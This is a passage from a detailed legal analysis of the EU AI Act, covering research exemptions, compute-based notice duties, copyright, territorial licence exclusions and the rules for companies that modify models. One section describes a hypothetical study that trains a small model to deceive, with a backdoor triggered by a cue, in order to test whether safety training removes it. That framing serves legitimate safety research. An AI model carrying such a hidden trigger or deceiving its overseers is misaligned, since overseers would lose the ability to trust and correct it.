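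There is some doubt about whether the other two provisions apply to general-purpose models. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that these models have exceptions of their own, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI models" without mentioning general-purpose ones. The argument is not very convincing, since Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" with certain features. A careful developer would still keep evidence for all three provisions.

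### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act does not define "scientific research and development" or product-oriented research, but Recital 25 distinguishes them. The distinction matters mainly once a system is in use, because Article 2(8) protects product-oriented research only until the resulting system goes on the market or into service, when the Act starts to apply to it. A system built and used solely for scientific research and development stays outside the Act even after people start using it. Any other system remains subject to the Act even if its users do research with it.

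Recital 109 would exempt people who develop *or* use models for scientific research from the duties on providers of general-purpose models, whereas Article 2(6) requires a scientific purpose at both stages. Pistillo objects that a recital can't override an article. The difference doesn't affect a scientist who only uses another company's model, because that scientist isn't its provider. It could matter to a company that built a model for general use and now keeps it only for experiments, and that company would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

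The legal scholar Michèle Finck examines how much counts as science in her 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. In its announcement of the article, the University of Tübingen described the exemptions as among the Act's "most complex and under-examined" aspects. Finck draws a parallel with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Pistillo notes that, under a GDPR recital, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research.

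If the AI Act used the word as broadly as the GDPR does, much of the work at a commercial AI laboratory would qualify, and Recital 25's contrast would have little effect. The GDPR relaxes only some of its rules for researchers, whereas Article 2(6) exempts qualifying systems and models from the entire AI Act. A court would therefore have good reason to read the AI Act's exemption more narrowly, and Pistillo cites Finck as saying that only *scientific* research and development benefits from it.

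A narrow reading has drawbacks too. Kostov (2026) suggests that even a complete exclusion may protect scientific freedom too little if it covers only research done for the "sole purpose" of science. Some funders require non-profit research institutions to work with companies, as Meszaros and colleagues point out, and even honest researchers may struggle to tell whether their work will have practical applications. Meszaros and colleagues would look at the activity and treat the institution's public or private status as only an indication. A company's research unit can therefore qualify in principle, and Wernick and Meding report that some commentators accept this for units such as Google Health under certain circumstances. But the unit would have to show that its project was separate from the company's products. New York's law, by contrast, has an exemption specifically for universities.

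### The comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo looks for a dividing line in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research and exempts scientific research from some of its rules. REACH defines scientific research as work done "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives the example of scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

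Pistillo draws two tests, scale and purpose, from these definitions. Under these tests, a contained laboratory experiment to find out how a model behaves is scientific, while work to improve a company's models, products or training process is product-oriented.

However, some pure science is also done on a very large scale. Pistillo acknowledges this problem and gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider was built to look for the Higgs boson, and about 3,000 people signed one of the papers announcing its discovery, but the work was not product development. Advanced AI may also make large scientific projects more common. Neither the GDPR's description of scientific research nor Article 2(6) mentions scale.

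The objection works against the size limit in the REACH definition, but not against the requirement for controlled conditions. The agency's guidance explains controlled conditions as measures that limit the exposure of people and the environment to a substance. The collider is huge and tightly controlled. For AI, the equivalent would be a model that runs without internet access, on servers that only a few named researchers can reach. Such controls don't prove that the work is science, since a company can develop a product under the same controls, but they make it easier to show that nobody used the model for anything else.

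That leaves purpose as the main test, which Pistillo fears is too vague on its own. A laboratory might study a new way for models to learn, publish the results and then adopt the method for its next commercial model. One workable distinction is between using the knowledge gained from the research and using the experimental model itself. If the company's product team reads the paper and builds a new model, the experimental model may still have served only science. The claim of a sole scientific purpose becomes much weaker if the team uses the experimental model or trains a product on its output. The exclusion in Article 2(6) expressly covers a model's output, but only while the model meets the sole-purpose condition.

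REACH also shows that the label "scientific" does not settle whether research is product-oriented. Its definition of product-oriented research begins with the words "any scientific development", so even excellent science can fall within it.

### A deception study, an interpretability experiment and a coding model

Suppose the company's Paris engineers use three models, so that the exclusions matter in each case.

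The first is a small model that the engineers train to deceive. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. They might give a model a hidden backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only on a particular cue, and then apply ordinary safety training to see whether the behaviour survives. Pistillo considers this a plausible example of scientific research because the study is contained and aims to learn how a failure works. If the engineers built the model for the study and use it for nothing else, Article 2(6) should cover it.

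The company may not need the exclusion for the model itself. Training a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission changed its proposed threshold after a public consultation, having decided that smaller models trained only for research by academic groups and non-profits did not represent what the Act should cover. But a small model can still be part of an AI system, and Article 2(6) would then exempt the system.

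The company's claim to the research exclusion is weaker if the engineers start from a copy of its largest model and retrain it to deceive, because the company developed the original for general use. Pistillo suggests that, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", a system built specially for science might qualify even if the model inside it doesn't. Another commentator in the same volume disagrees. The company could strengthen its case by keeping the retrained copy separate, with its own research plan and access list.

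The second use is an interpretability experiment, in which researchers try to work out what a model computes internally. OpenAI trained models similar in design to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the internal computations easier to separate. Pistillo cites this as another example of scientific research. There is a strong case that Article 2(6) excludes a model built only for such an experiment, even if a commercial company trained it.

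If the Paris team instead examines the company's unreleased frontier model, that model doesn't qualify for the scientific research exclusion, because the company didn't develop it solely for science. The examination can still come under Article 2(8), as research on a model before it reaches the market. The company loses that protection if other engineers in Paris already use the model for everyday work, since a system containing it is then in service. The company therefore needs to know how the rest of the office uses the model, because the team's own work may be the same in both cases.

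The third model is a frontier model that writes code for its successor. Article 2(6) almost certainly does not exclude it, because the model has many uses and the successor is a future product. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research include training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems and ways to make better use of computer chips, both typical tasks for such a model. Science would have to be the model's only purpose, so it would not be enough for the company to argue, correctly, that building a more capable AI is a scientific problem.

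Article 2(8) exempts work on the successor model until that model goes on the market or into service. It doesn't exempt the coding model, which is already in use as a tool. Pistillo makes this distinction, which refutes the argument that everything inside a development laboratory is development.

The company's best argument comes from Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are on the market. The wording doesn't require the model to be the subject of the research, and a model that writes code for another model is literally being used for development. The word "prototyping" suggests that legislators were thinking of unfinished models, but the text is broad enough to support the company's reading.

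Recital 97 is the main difficulty. The Paris engineers use the coding model every day through an agent, so the Commission can argue that the model already counts as placed on the market and that the exception has ended. The Commission's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they meet their duties, also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It would be odd if using a model for that purpose took it outside the definition. But the code's measures are for providers, so they don't prove that an unreleased model has a provider. The company would be safer keeping the agent out of the Paris office than relying on the exception in Article 3(63).

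### Sharing a model with partners or the public

Passing a model to others weakens the research exclusions further. Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering in-house research and direct use by a research collaborator, but possibly not publication, because it mentions putting into service and not placing on the market. Meszaros and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent. The narrower reading is closer to the text. A public upload may also fail the "sole purpose" requirement, because people who download the model can use it for any purpose.

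A German university that receives the small deception model under a research-only agreement therefore has a good case for the research exclusion. Its case would be weaker if it received the frontier model under the same agreement. If the university is testing that model for the company before release, Article 2(8) fits better, and the contract should limit the university to testing and require it to delete its copy afterwards. The company could also argue that a free copy for researchers isn't a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". On that question, the Blue Guide considers how regular the supplies are and what the supplier intends. An occasional gift from a charity probably wouldn't count as commercial, but a company that shares its main model and hopes for findings it can use has a weaker argument.

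Wernick and Meding recommend that researchers who want to publish release only a model, without the interface that would turn it into a system, and attach terms that restrict it to scientific research. This is sensible advice for researchers worried about the rules on high-risk systems, which don't apply to bare models. It does much less for a general-purpose model, as they acknowledge, because the provider's duties attach to the model itself. A company can avoid risking those duties by publishing its research paper without releasing the weights.

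## EU duties that reach back to training once a release is planned

Assume that no EU office uses the Singapore company's model and no European product depends on it, so the only link to the Union is a release the company may be planning. If the company keeps the model out of the Union, EU law does not require it to produce documents or run safety tests. If it later sells the model there, it has to account for work it did in Singapore, possibly years earlier. One duty can fall due before the release, while the model is still in training.

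### Notice to the Commission during training

Article 52 requires the provider of a model that meets the condition for systemic risk to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, the condition is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they usually know that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP long before it does. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the notice is due within two weeks. A run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over 100 days would pass the threshold on the eleventh day,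 but the notice could be due before the run starts.

The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by 30%. A developer that plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up slightly over the threshold, and the Commission expects it to keep checking. The count includes computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. If the developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing used for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which it distilled this one.

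In the notice, the developer gives the model's compute to two significant figures and explains how it reached that number. It can also argue there that the model exceptionally carries no systemic risk, using forecasts of the model's abilities if training isn't finished. It can't rely on its safeguards for this, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The other duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and impose a fine.

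### Who has to notify

Article 2(8) excludes development work from the Act until the model reaches the market, but Article 52 seems to require a notice about that work. The European Commission acknowledged the problem in early 2025. It called the exclusion a general rule, said that some duties "explicitly or implicitly" concern the development phase, and promised to clarify. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation in the final version.

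Article 52 requires providers to notify the European Commission of large enough models, and a developer with no plans for Europe doesn't fit the definition of a provider. Some of the Commission's shorter explanations sound as if anyone who trains such a model must notify, wherever they are and whatever they plan to do with it. In one, the Commission writes that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", but this sentence is also about providers. The Commission can designate models it hasn't heard about, but designation only settles how the Act classifies a model, and the duties still apply only to providers.

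On the narrowest reading, nobody has to notify until the model enters the market. This reading fits the definition of a provider, the exclusion in Article 2(8) and the word "once" in Recital 97. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, also describes the Act as regulating only models on the EU market.

The narrow reading would leave the words "will be met" with almost no purpose, because a developer that enters with a finished model already knows how much computing it used. The words would matter only if a developer entered with a model below the threshold and later trained it past that point. The narrow reading also conflicts with Recital 112, which explains that the notice helps the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market" of these models, because a notice sent after entry comes too late for that.

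The remaining reading is based on intention, so a developer must notify if it plans to enter the EU market. The European Commission's more careful wording supports this reading. Its online answers refer to models "to be placed on the EU market", and its guidelines refer to training a model "with a view to placing" it there. This reading is probably right, because it gives the early notice a purpose without requiring notice of every large model in the world, and because courts often let a specific rule, such as the one on notice, prevail over a general exclusion.

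The Commission's interpretation that a planned release triggers the duty to notify is open to challenge. The definition of a provider covers a developer that "places" a model on the market, in the present tense, and Article 52 doesn't mention plans. A company facing a fine for late notice could reasonably argue that a penalty needs a clearer legal basis. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own interpretation, so a company planning a European launch would be wise to notify.

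The Act sets no test for whether a company intends to release a model in the EU. A launch date in a board paper, a European sales budget or talks with an EU customer would be good evidence. The case is harder when a company wants to see how the model performs before deciding whether to release it there. If the company is seriously considering a release, the Commission could argue that it is training the model with a view to entering the EU market. A notice takes little work to prepare, but an undecided company has some reason to hesitate, because a notice draws the AI Office's attention and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

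### A lifecycle that starts with pre-training

Several of a provider's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, not with smaller experiments before it. Anything the developer then does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, including fine-tuning and new versions sold under new names. The Commission said in a 2026 answer that it chose this broad approach because nobody has found a good way to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

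A company that pre-trains a model in 2027, fine-tunes it in 2028 and sells the result in Paris in 2029 therefore needs records going back to 2027 and can't treat the 2029 version as a new product. The rule can also help developers, because a model released in 2026 may still benefit from the transition period that ends in August 2027 if an earlier version from the same pre-training run was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

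*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the duties as applying from the start of the pre-training run once a model qualifies as general-purpose. That is a fair account of how far back a provider's duties go, but not every developer is a provider. A model that never enters the EU can go through its whole lifecycle without anyone having EU duties for it.

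The guidelines are harder to apply to a company that enters the EU market late. They date the duties for systemic risk from when the model meets the condition, normally when it passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute. On a literal reading, a company that entered two years later would already have been in breach for two years, although it had no European plans at the time.

The Commission avoided a similar result when the rules began to apply. It expected developers that had trained, or were still training, a model with systemic risk for later release to notify within two weeks of 2 August 2025, rather than within two weeks of the model passing the threshold. By analogy, a company that decides later to enter the EU market should have two weeks from that decision. The guidelines don't address this, so the company should raise it with the AI Office as soon as it decides to enter.

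### Risk assessment and security

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text of Article 55 as amended in July. Providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess risks, including those that stem from its development. They must also secure the model and its "physical infrastructure". Article 55 does not limit this duty to servers in the Union, so it would cover the Singapore company's data centre in Singapore.

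The Commission expects this work to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough checks before important decisions. A company that plans a European release from the outset should therefore start during training, and the AI Office wants to begin talking to it then. It is less clear how much of that contact is compulsory because, as Orrick observes, the guidelines call for proactive reporting without always identifying a legal duty to report.

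The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what to do before release. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to create, implement and update a safety and security framework, which sets out how they will keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. The law firm Kennedys adds that they notify the AI Office of the framework, carry out lighter evaluations at chosen points in the lifecycle and reassess the framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market. They also have to be able to show why they consider the remaining risks acceptable.

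The code is voluntary and, according to the European Commission, adds no duties to those in the Act. A provider can comply with the Act by other adequate means, though it should then expect more questions from the AI Office. Companies that may become providers later can also sign. Signing doesn't put a model on the market, but a company that signed would find it harder to claim that it had no plans for the European market.

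Article 55, including its duty to report serious incidents, does not apply to a developer that never enters the EU market. A developer that trains a model in 2027 and enters in 2029 can still evaluate the finished model, perhaps with better tests than existed during training, but it can't retroactively secure the servers. If too many people had access to the weights in 2027, one of them may have made a copy that later security measures can't retrieve. The company should reconstruct who had access and when. If it has deleted the logs, its risk assessment should treat an undetected theft as a real possibility.

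### Documentation and the training summary

Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, which the AI Office can request. The provider must also give information to companies that build systems on the model and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, following the AI Office's template. A developer that stays out of the EU market does not have to disclose its training methods or publish anything about its data.

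Some of the missing information is easy to recover. For example, the documentation must include the energy used in training, which a company that didn't measure it can estimate from the amount of computing. If a signatory can't make an estimate because it lacks critical information about its hardware or computing, under the code it records what is missing. This could happen to a company that rented its servers from a firm that has since deleted the usage records.

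The training summary is harder to reconstruct, because a company can't calculate which books or websites went into a model. It needs a list of its sources. If the company deleted the raw data and the engineers who collected it have left, it may be unable to write an honest summary with enough detail. The guidelines make some allowance for lost information about training data, but only for models on the market before 2 August 2025.

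### Copyright

A late entrant may find the copyright policy the hardest duty to satisfy. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and respect "a reservation of rights" under a 2019 directive. Authors and publishers use such a reservation to opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works on which much AI training depends. Recital 106 extends this expectation to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. Its purpose is to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker copyright rules.

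Even if the Singapore company's copying was lawful in Singapore, the Commission has the better argument that Article 53's copyright duty applies to the company. The Commission could argue that the article imposes the duty on everyone who enters the market and that the recital only explains what the policy has to cover. The company could argue that copyright is territorial, so EU law never governed the copying, and that a recital can't extend a law's articles. But on the company's view, a developer could avoid most of the duty by moving its training abroad. The duty is a condition of selling in the EU and doesn't make the copying in Singapore unlawful after the fact.

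The company's web crawler might have ignored a French newspaper's opt-out in 2027, and by 2029 the articles would already have influenced the weights. The guidelines excuse providers from retraining a model, or making it "unlearn" particular data, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Again, this relief covers only models on the market before 2 August 2025.

The company could argue that Article 53 requires it only to "put in place" a policy, and that a policy adopted in 2029 need only cover training after that point. This reading is plausible but conflicts with the Commission's view that the policy must apply throughout the lifecycle. A company that wants the option of releasing in Europe would do better to respect opt-outs from the start and record the ones its crawler finds.

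If the records can't be repaired, the company can train a new model for Europe. A new pre-training run starts a new lifecycle with clean records, but at great expense. Distillation would be cheaper, but it is less certain to produce what counts as a new model. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The company could reasonably argue that a smaller model trained from scratch on the larger model's output is separate, and the larger model's training doesn't count towards the smaller one's compute. But the company would still have to explain where that output came from.

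### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative by written mandate before release. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55, keeps a copy of the documentation available for ten years after release, and deals with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

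A company that never enters the EU market doesn't need a representative there. A company that enters late has nothing to reconstruct for this duty, but a sensible representative will ask for the old records before accepting the job. Gaps in the records from 2027 may therefore be discovered before the Commission asks about them. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

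### A company that changes its mind

The table follows the Singapore company through a change of plan. The right-hand column uses the reading based on intention.

| Date | What the company does | Position under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The board approves a model of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and decides against a European release | No notice due |
| 1 February 2027 | Starts a 100-day pre-training run | The lifecycle begins, but the model has no provider |
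| 11 February 2027 | Passes 10^25 FLOP | No notice due |
| 12 May 2027 | Finishes the run and lets staff in Singapore use the model | No duties |
| June 2028 | Uses a further 20% of compute on reinforcement learning | Still the same model, now at about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 March 2029 | The board decides to sell the model in the EU from September | The two weeks for notice begin, and the company should start its risk and security work |
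| 15 March 2029 | Notifies the Commission | Last day for notice |
| 1 September 2029 | Gives the first European customer access | Documentation, training summary, copyright policy and representative must be in place |
| 1 September 2039 | Still sells the model | The representative's ten-year duty to keep the documentation ends |

On the widest reading, the notice would have been due by 25 January 2027, two weeks after the board approved the compute. On the narrowest, the company could wait until it entered the market and notify by 15 September 2029. Because these deadlines are more than two and a half years apart, the board's reasons for its first decision matter. Minutes showing that the board ruled out a European release support the company's account. If they show that it postponed the question until the first test results arrived, the Commission could argue that the company was considering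 a European release all along.

The date of the second decision may also be disputed. If the company hired a European sales director in November 2028, the Commission might say that the company had already decided to enter by then and that its notice in March was about four months late.

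## How a foreign model enters the EU through another company's product

A developer that never sells in Europe may still have its model sold there inside another company's product. Suppose a Singapore company licenses its model to a software firm in Osaka, which builds it into a customer-service assistant and later sells the assistant in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Singapore company can become the provider of a general-purpose AI model on the day the assistant goes on sale in Spain, even if it has no customers or staff in Europe and no plans to sell there.

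The Osaka firm is an integrator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The firm will normally be the provider of the assistant, which is an AI system. It is harder to decide which company is the provider of the model inside the assistant, and so has to account for how the model was trained.

### Supply inside and outside the Union

The case is easier when the integrator is in the Union. If the Singapore company licenses the model to a firm in Lyon, the model counts as placed on the market under paragraph 57 of the European Commission's guidelines, and the Singapore company counts as its provider. The Lyon firm is responsible for the system it builds. A clause forbidding sales in Europe probably wouldn't change this, because the Lyon engineers already use the model in the Union when they build on it.

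Under paragraph 58, the Singapore company's model counts as placed on the Union market once the Osaka firm's assistant goes on sale or into service there. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. Under paragraph 59, the Singapore company is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the Union. If the Singapore company has met these conditions, the Osaka firm becomes the provider of the model as well as of the assistant.

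A developer whose licence doesn't mention territory can come under EU law because of where its customers sell. It must appoint an EU representative before the model reaches the EU market, but it may not learn of a customer's sales there until months later, if at all. At a minimum, its contracts should require customers to give notice before they sell in the EU.

The Osaka firm doesn't need its own copy of the model. Its assistant could send each question to the Singapore company's servers and pass back the answer. The guidelines make no exception for this arrangement. If all the requests come from the Osaka firm's servers, the Singapore company can't stop them by blocking European internet addresses.

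Paragraph 58 applies only if a system contains the model. A Japanese publisher that uses the model to translate novels and sells the books in Spain has exported only the model's output. The Commission's separate example about essential internal processes doesn't specify whose processes count, but it comes from a passage in Recital 97 about providers using their own models. The example therefore probably doesn't make the Singapore company responsible for the publisher's books.

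### Whether guidelines can move the duty

Neither company clearly fits the Act's definition of a provider. The Singapore company developed the model but didn't take it to Spain. The Osaka firm did that, without having developed or commissioned the model.

The Commission has a decent argument for treating the Singapore company as the provider by default. A developer that grants a worldwide licence has arguably supplied its model for use everywhere, including Spain, and so made it available on the Union market. The definition of making available, which a footnote to paragraph 59 refers to, also explains why an exclusion should work, since a developer that forbids use in the Union has not supplied the model for that market. The Singapore company could still reply that it placed nothing on the market under its own name, as a provider must, because the assistant carries only the Osaka firm's brand.

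The argument for making the Osaka firm the provider is weaker. An effective exclusion doesn't turn the firm into a developer. Article 25 of the Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, but the Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models, and non-binding guidelines can't add one. If fined, the Osaka firm could argue that the Commission had invented a kind of provider that the legislators left out.

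If the court agreed, people in Spain would be using a model with no provider. A court might stretch the definition to avoid that result, but the Osaka firm has the better argument on the text.

The Singapore company can be more confident because its exclusion relies on the statute's definition of "making available". The Commission would also find it awkward to fine a company for following the Commission's published interpretation.

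In an example in paragraph 51, a company that has another company develop a model on its behalf, and then places that model on the market, is the provider. The Osaka firm could therefore become the provider by commissioning a model and selling it under its own name. If it instead licensed a finished model, calling that model "commissioned" in the contract would be unlikely to persuade anyone.

### What an exclusion has to say

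The guidelines don't prescribe any particular wording. A notice that a model is "not currently offered in Europe" is unlikely to be enough, because it describes the developer's sales policy and doesn't prohibit anything. Two licences show how much the wording matters.

The Chinese technology company Tencent released its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 under a licence that clearly excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Tencent, 2025). The licence opens with a statement in capital letters that it does not apply in those places, and it grants rights only for a "Territory" that leaves them out. Licensees may distribute the model, or products that use it, only inside the Territory, and giving people access over the internet counts as distribution. Licensees also may not use the model's output outside the Territory, so displaying a poster in Berlin that was made with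 the generator in Tokyo would breach the licence. The restrictions extend to models trained to imitate Hunyuan. Licensees must pass the rules of use on to their own customers, and the first rule bans use outside the Territory.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models (those that handle images as well as text) to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU may sell such products in the EU and may have developers in its EU office work with the models.

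The Osaka firm could therefore build its assistant on Llama 4 and sell it in Spain, while a firm in Madrid could not get a licence to build the same assistant. Meta's clause excludes certain licensees and leaves the Union market open, so it fails the test in paragraph 59. On the Commission's reading, Meta would be the provider of the model in the Osaka firm's product. (Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so the transition period for older models may apply.)

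### What the developer has to do

A developer's conduct can also undermine a well-worded exclusion. If the Singapore company's licence bans European use but its sales team helps the Osaka firm plan the Spanish launch, the exclusion is not unequivocal.

Blocking access is useful evidence that a developer is serious about its licence terms. *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* (Durner) reports that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the download pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a barrier with a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. People can get around such a barrier by disguising their location. The guidelines don't require a perfect barrier, or expressly require any technical barrier, but a developer that serves European downloads without any check will find it harder to show that it is serious about those terms.

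A developer has more control over a model offered through an API than over one that customers download. With an API, it can require customers to declare where they sell their products, check the declarations against the customers' websites and shut off access if a declaration is false. With a downloaded model, the developer depends on the contract, which should require customers to impose the same restriction on their own customers, report sales in the Union and stop using the model if the developer ends the licence.

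The developer's response to a breach may matter most in a dispute. Tencent's licence lets Tencent terminate for any breach, and the licensee must then delete the model. If the Singapore company learns in March that the assistant is on sale in Spain, it should demand in writing that the sales stop and end the licence if they don't. If it is still collecting royalties on Spanish sales in December, the Commission could reasonably conclude that it has accepted them. The guidelines don't cover undetected breaches, but a developer that took sensible precautions and didn't know about the breach has still excluded the Union market in any ordinary sense.

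### Newer licences without an exclusion

Both companies have since released important models without these restrictions. Tencent published a preview of its language model Hy3 in April 2026 under the Tencent Hy Community License Agreement (Tencent, *Hy3 preview*). The final version came out in July under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits, and Tencent (2026) invited developers worldwide to download it. According to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, the change removed geographical restrictions that had hindered the model's adoption. In a discussion on Tencent's *Hy3* download page, European users thanked the company for lifting the block.

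If the preview and final versions of Hy3 share a pre-training run, they count as one model, and any exclusion in the preview's licence has been of little use to Tencent since July.

Whether Meta's terms restrict use in the EU depends on the product. Meta removed a ban on EU access to multimodal models from its API terms in July 2026, according to *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The restriction remains in the separate licences for downloaded Llama models. Meta's smaller multimodal model Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). For the much larger Muse Spark Open, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a custom licence with "limited commercial terms" and mentions no territorial restriction.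 Because a company's newer terms can differ from its older ones, an integrator should read the licence for the exact version it uses.

### Open weights

A model enters the EU most directly when its developer posts the weights for anyone to download. The developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository, and it can't claim to have excluded the EU if its licence permits use everywhere. If the Osaka firm builds its assistant on such a model, the firm is responsible for the system and the developer is still the model's provider.

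The position is less clear if the licence excludes the EU but the file is available there. The developer can argue that it hasn't supplied the model for the Union market, and the Commission can answer that anyone in Madrid can download it. A licence and a download barrier together are much more convincing than a licence alone. But somebody in Brazil could still download the weights and repost them without the barrier. Paragraph 59 deals with companies that build the model into a system, and doesn't mention people who only repost it. A careful developer would ask the repository to remove the copy.

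Excluding the EU can also disqualify a model without systemic risk from the Act's open-source exemption. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission accepts user checks for safety, but not ones that unfairly discriminate by, for example, country of origin. A licence that excludes the whole EU would almost certainly not qualify. Tencent's older licence would fail anyway, because it requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the guidelines list user thresholds among the disqualifying terms. A developer whose exclusion is ineffective therefore has all the duties of a provider, without the open-source exemption.

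### Companies that modify the model

So far the Osaka firm has used the model without modifying it. If it trains the model further, separate rules in paragraphs 60 to 71 determine whether it becomes the provider of a new, modified model.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, a third of the relevant legal threshold applies instead.

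| Original model | Original compute | Line for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. By the same rule of thumb, the Osaka firm would have to train it on another 8.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of customer-service transcripts would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of even the lower threshold for systemic-risk models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

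The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch people who modify large models sooner than people who make the same change to small ones. But because of the fallback, the threshold is six times higher for a modifier that knows the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train than for one that doesn't, which gives modifiers a reason to ask the developer for the figure.

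Compute is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, which might considerably increase its systemic risk. Under the wording of the Commission's main test, a company that does this could be a provider even if it uses far less compute than the threshold. But the guidelines justify the threshold on the ground that the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests the opposite answer. It implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small modifications, and that makes sense only if the original model has a provider with duties in the EU.

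Who modifies the model also matters. If the Osaka firm fine-tunes it through the Singapore company's API, the weights never leave Singapore. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be important, so the Singapore company might count as the modifier, and the result as a further version of its own model.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, which the guidelines don't limit to the modification.

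### Documenting training the integrator never saw

An integrator that becomes the provider under paragraph 59 has no such limit on what it must document. If the Osaka firm leaves the excluded model unchanged, it has to document the whole model, including training done in Singapore before the two companies had any dealings. If it first modifies the model using a third as much compute as the original training, the rules for modifiers seem to let it document only its own work.

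The Commission is unlikely to have intended that. Recital 109, the source of the limit, describes modifiers as "complementing the already existing technical documentation", which implies that someone has documented the original. If the original developer excluded the EU, that documentation may not exist. The Commission could therefore argue that a company that heavily modifies an excluded model and sells it in the Union must account for the original as well, though this isn't explicit in the guidelines.

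The Osaka firm can do some of the work itself. It can test the model's behaviour, count the parameters if it has the weights, and estimate the compute if the developer has published the number of training tokens. It can't work out from the weights which websites the Singapore company copied or whether it respected publishers' opt-outs. If the Osaka firm uses the model only through an API, it can't secure the servers either. The Commission's allowance for missing information about training data doesn't cover new models.

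The Singapore company would have to supply the missing information. A contract could require it to describe the training process and data sources, keep its records and cooperate if the AI Office wants to examine the model. But a developer that has banned European use has little reason to agree, and a file prepared for EU regulators would make its ban look less than unequivocal. The Osaka firm would also be asking for help with sales that breach its licence.

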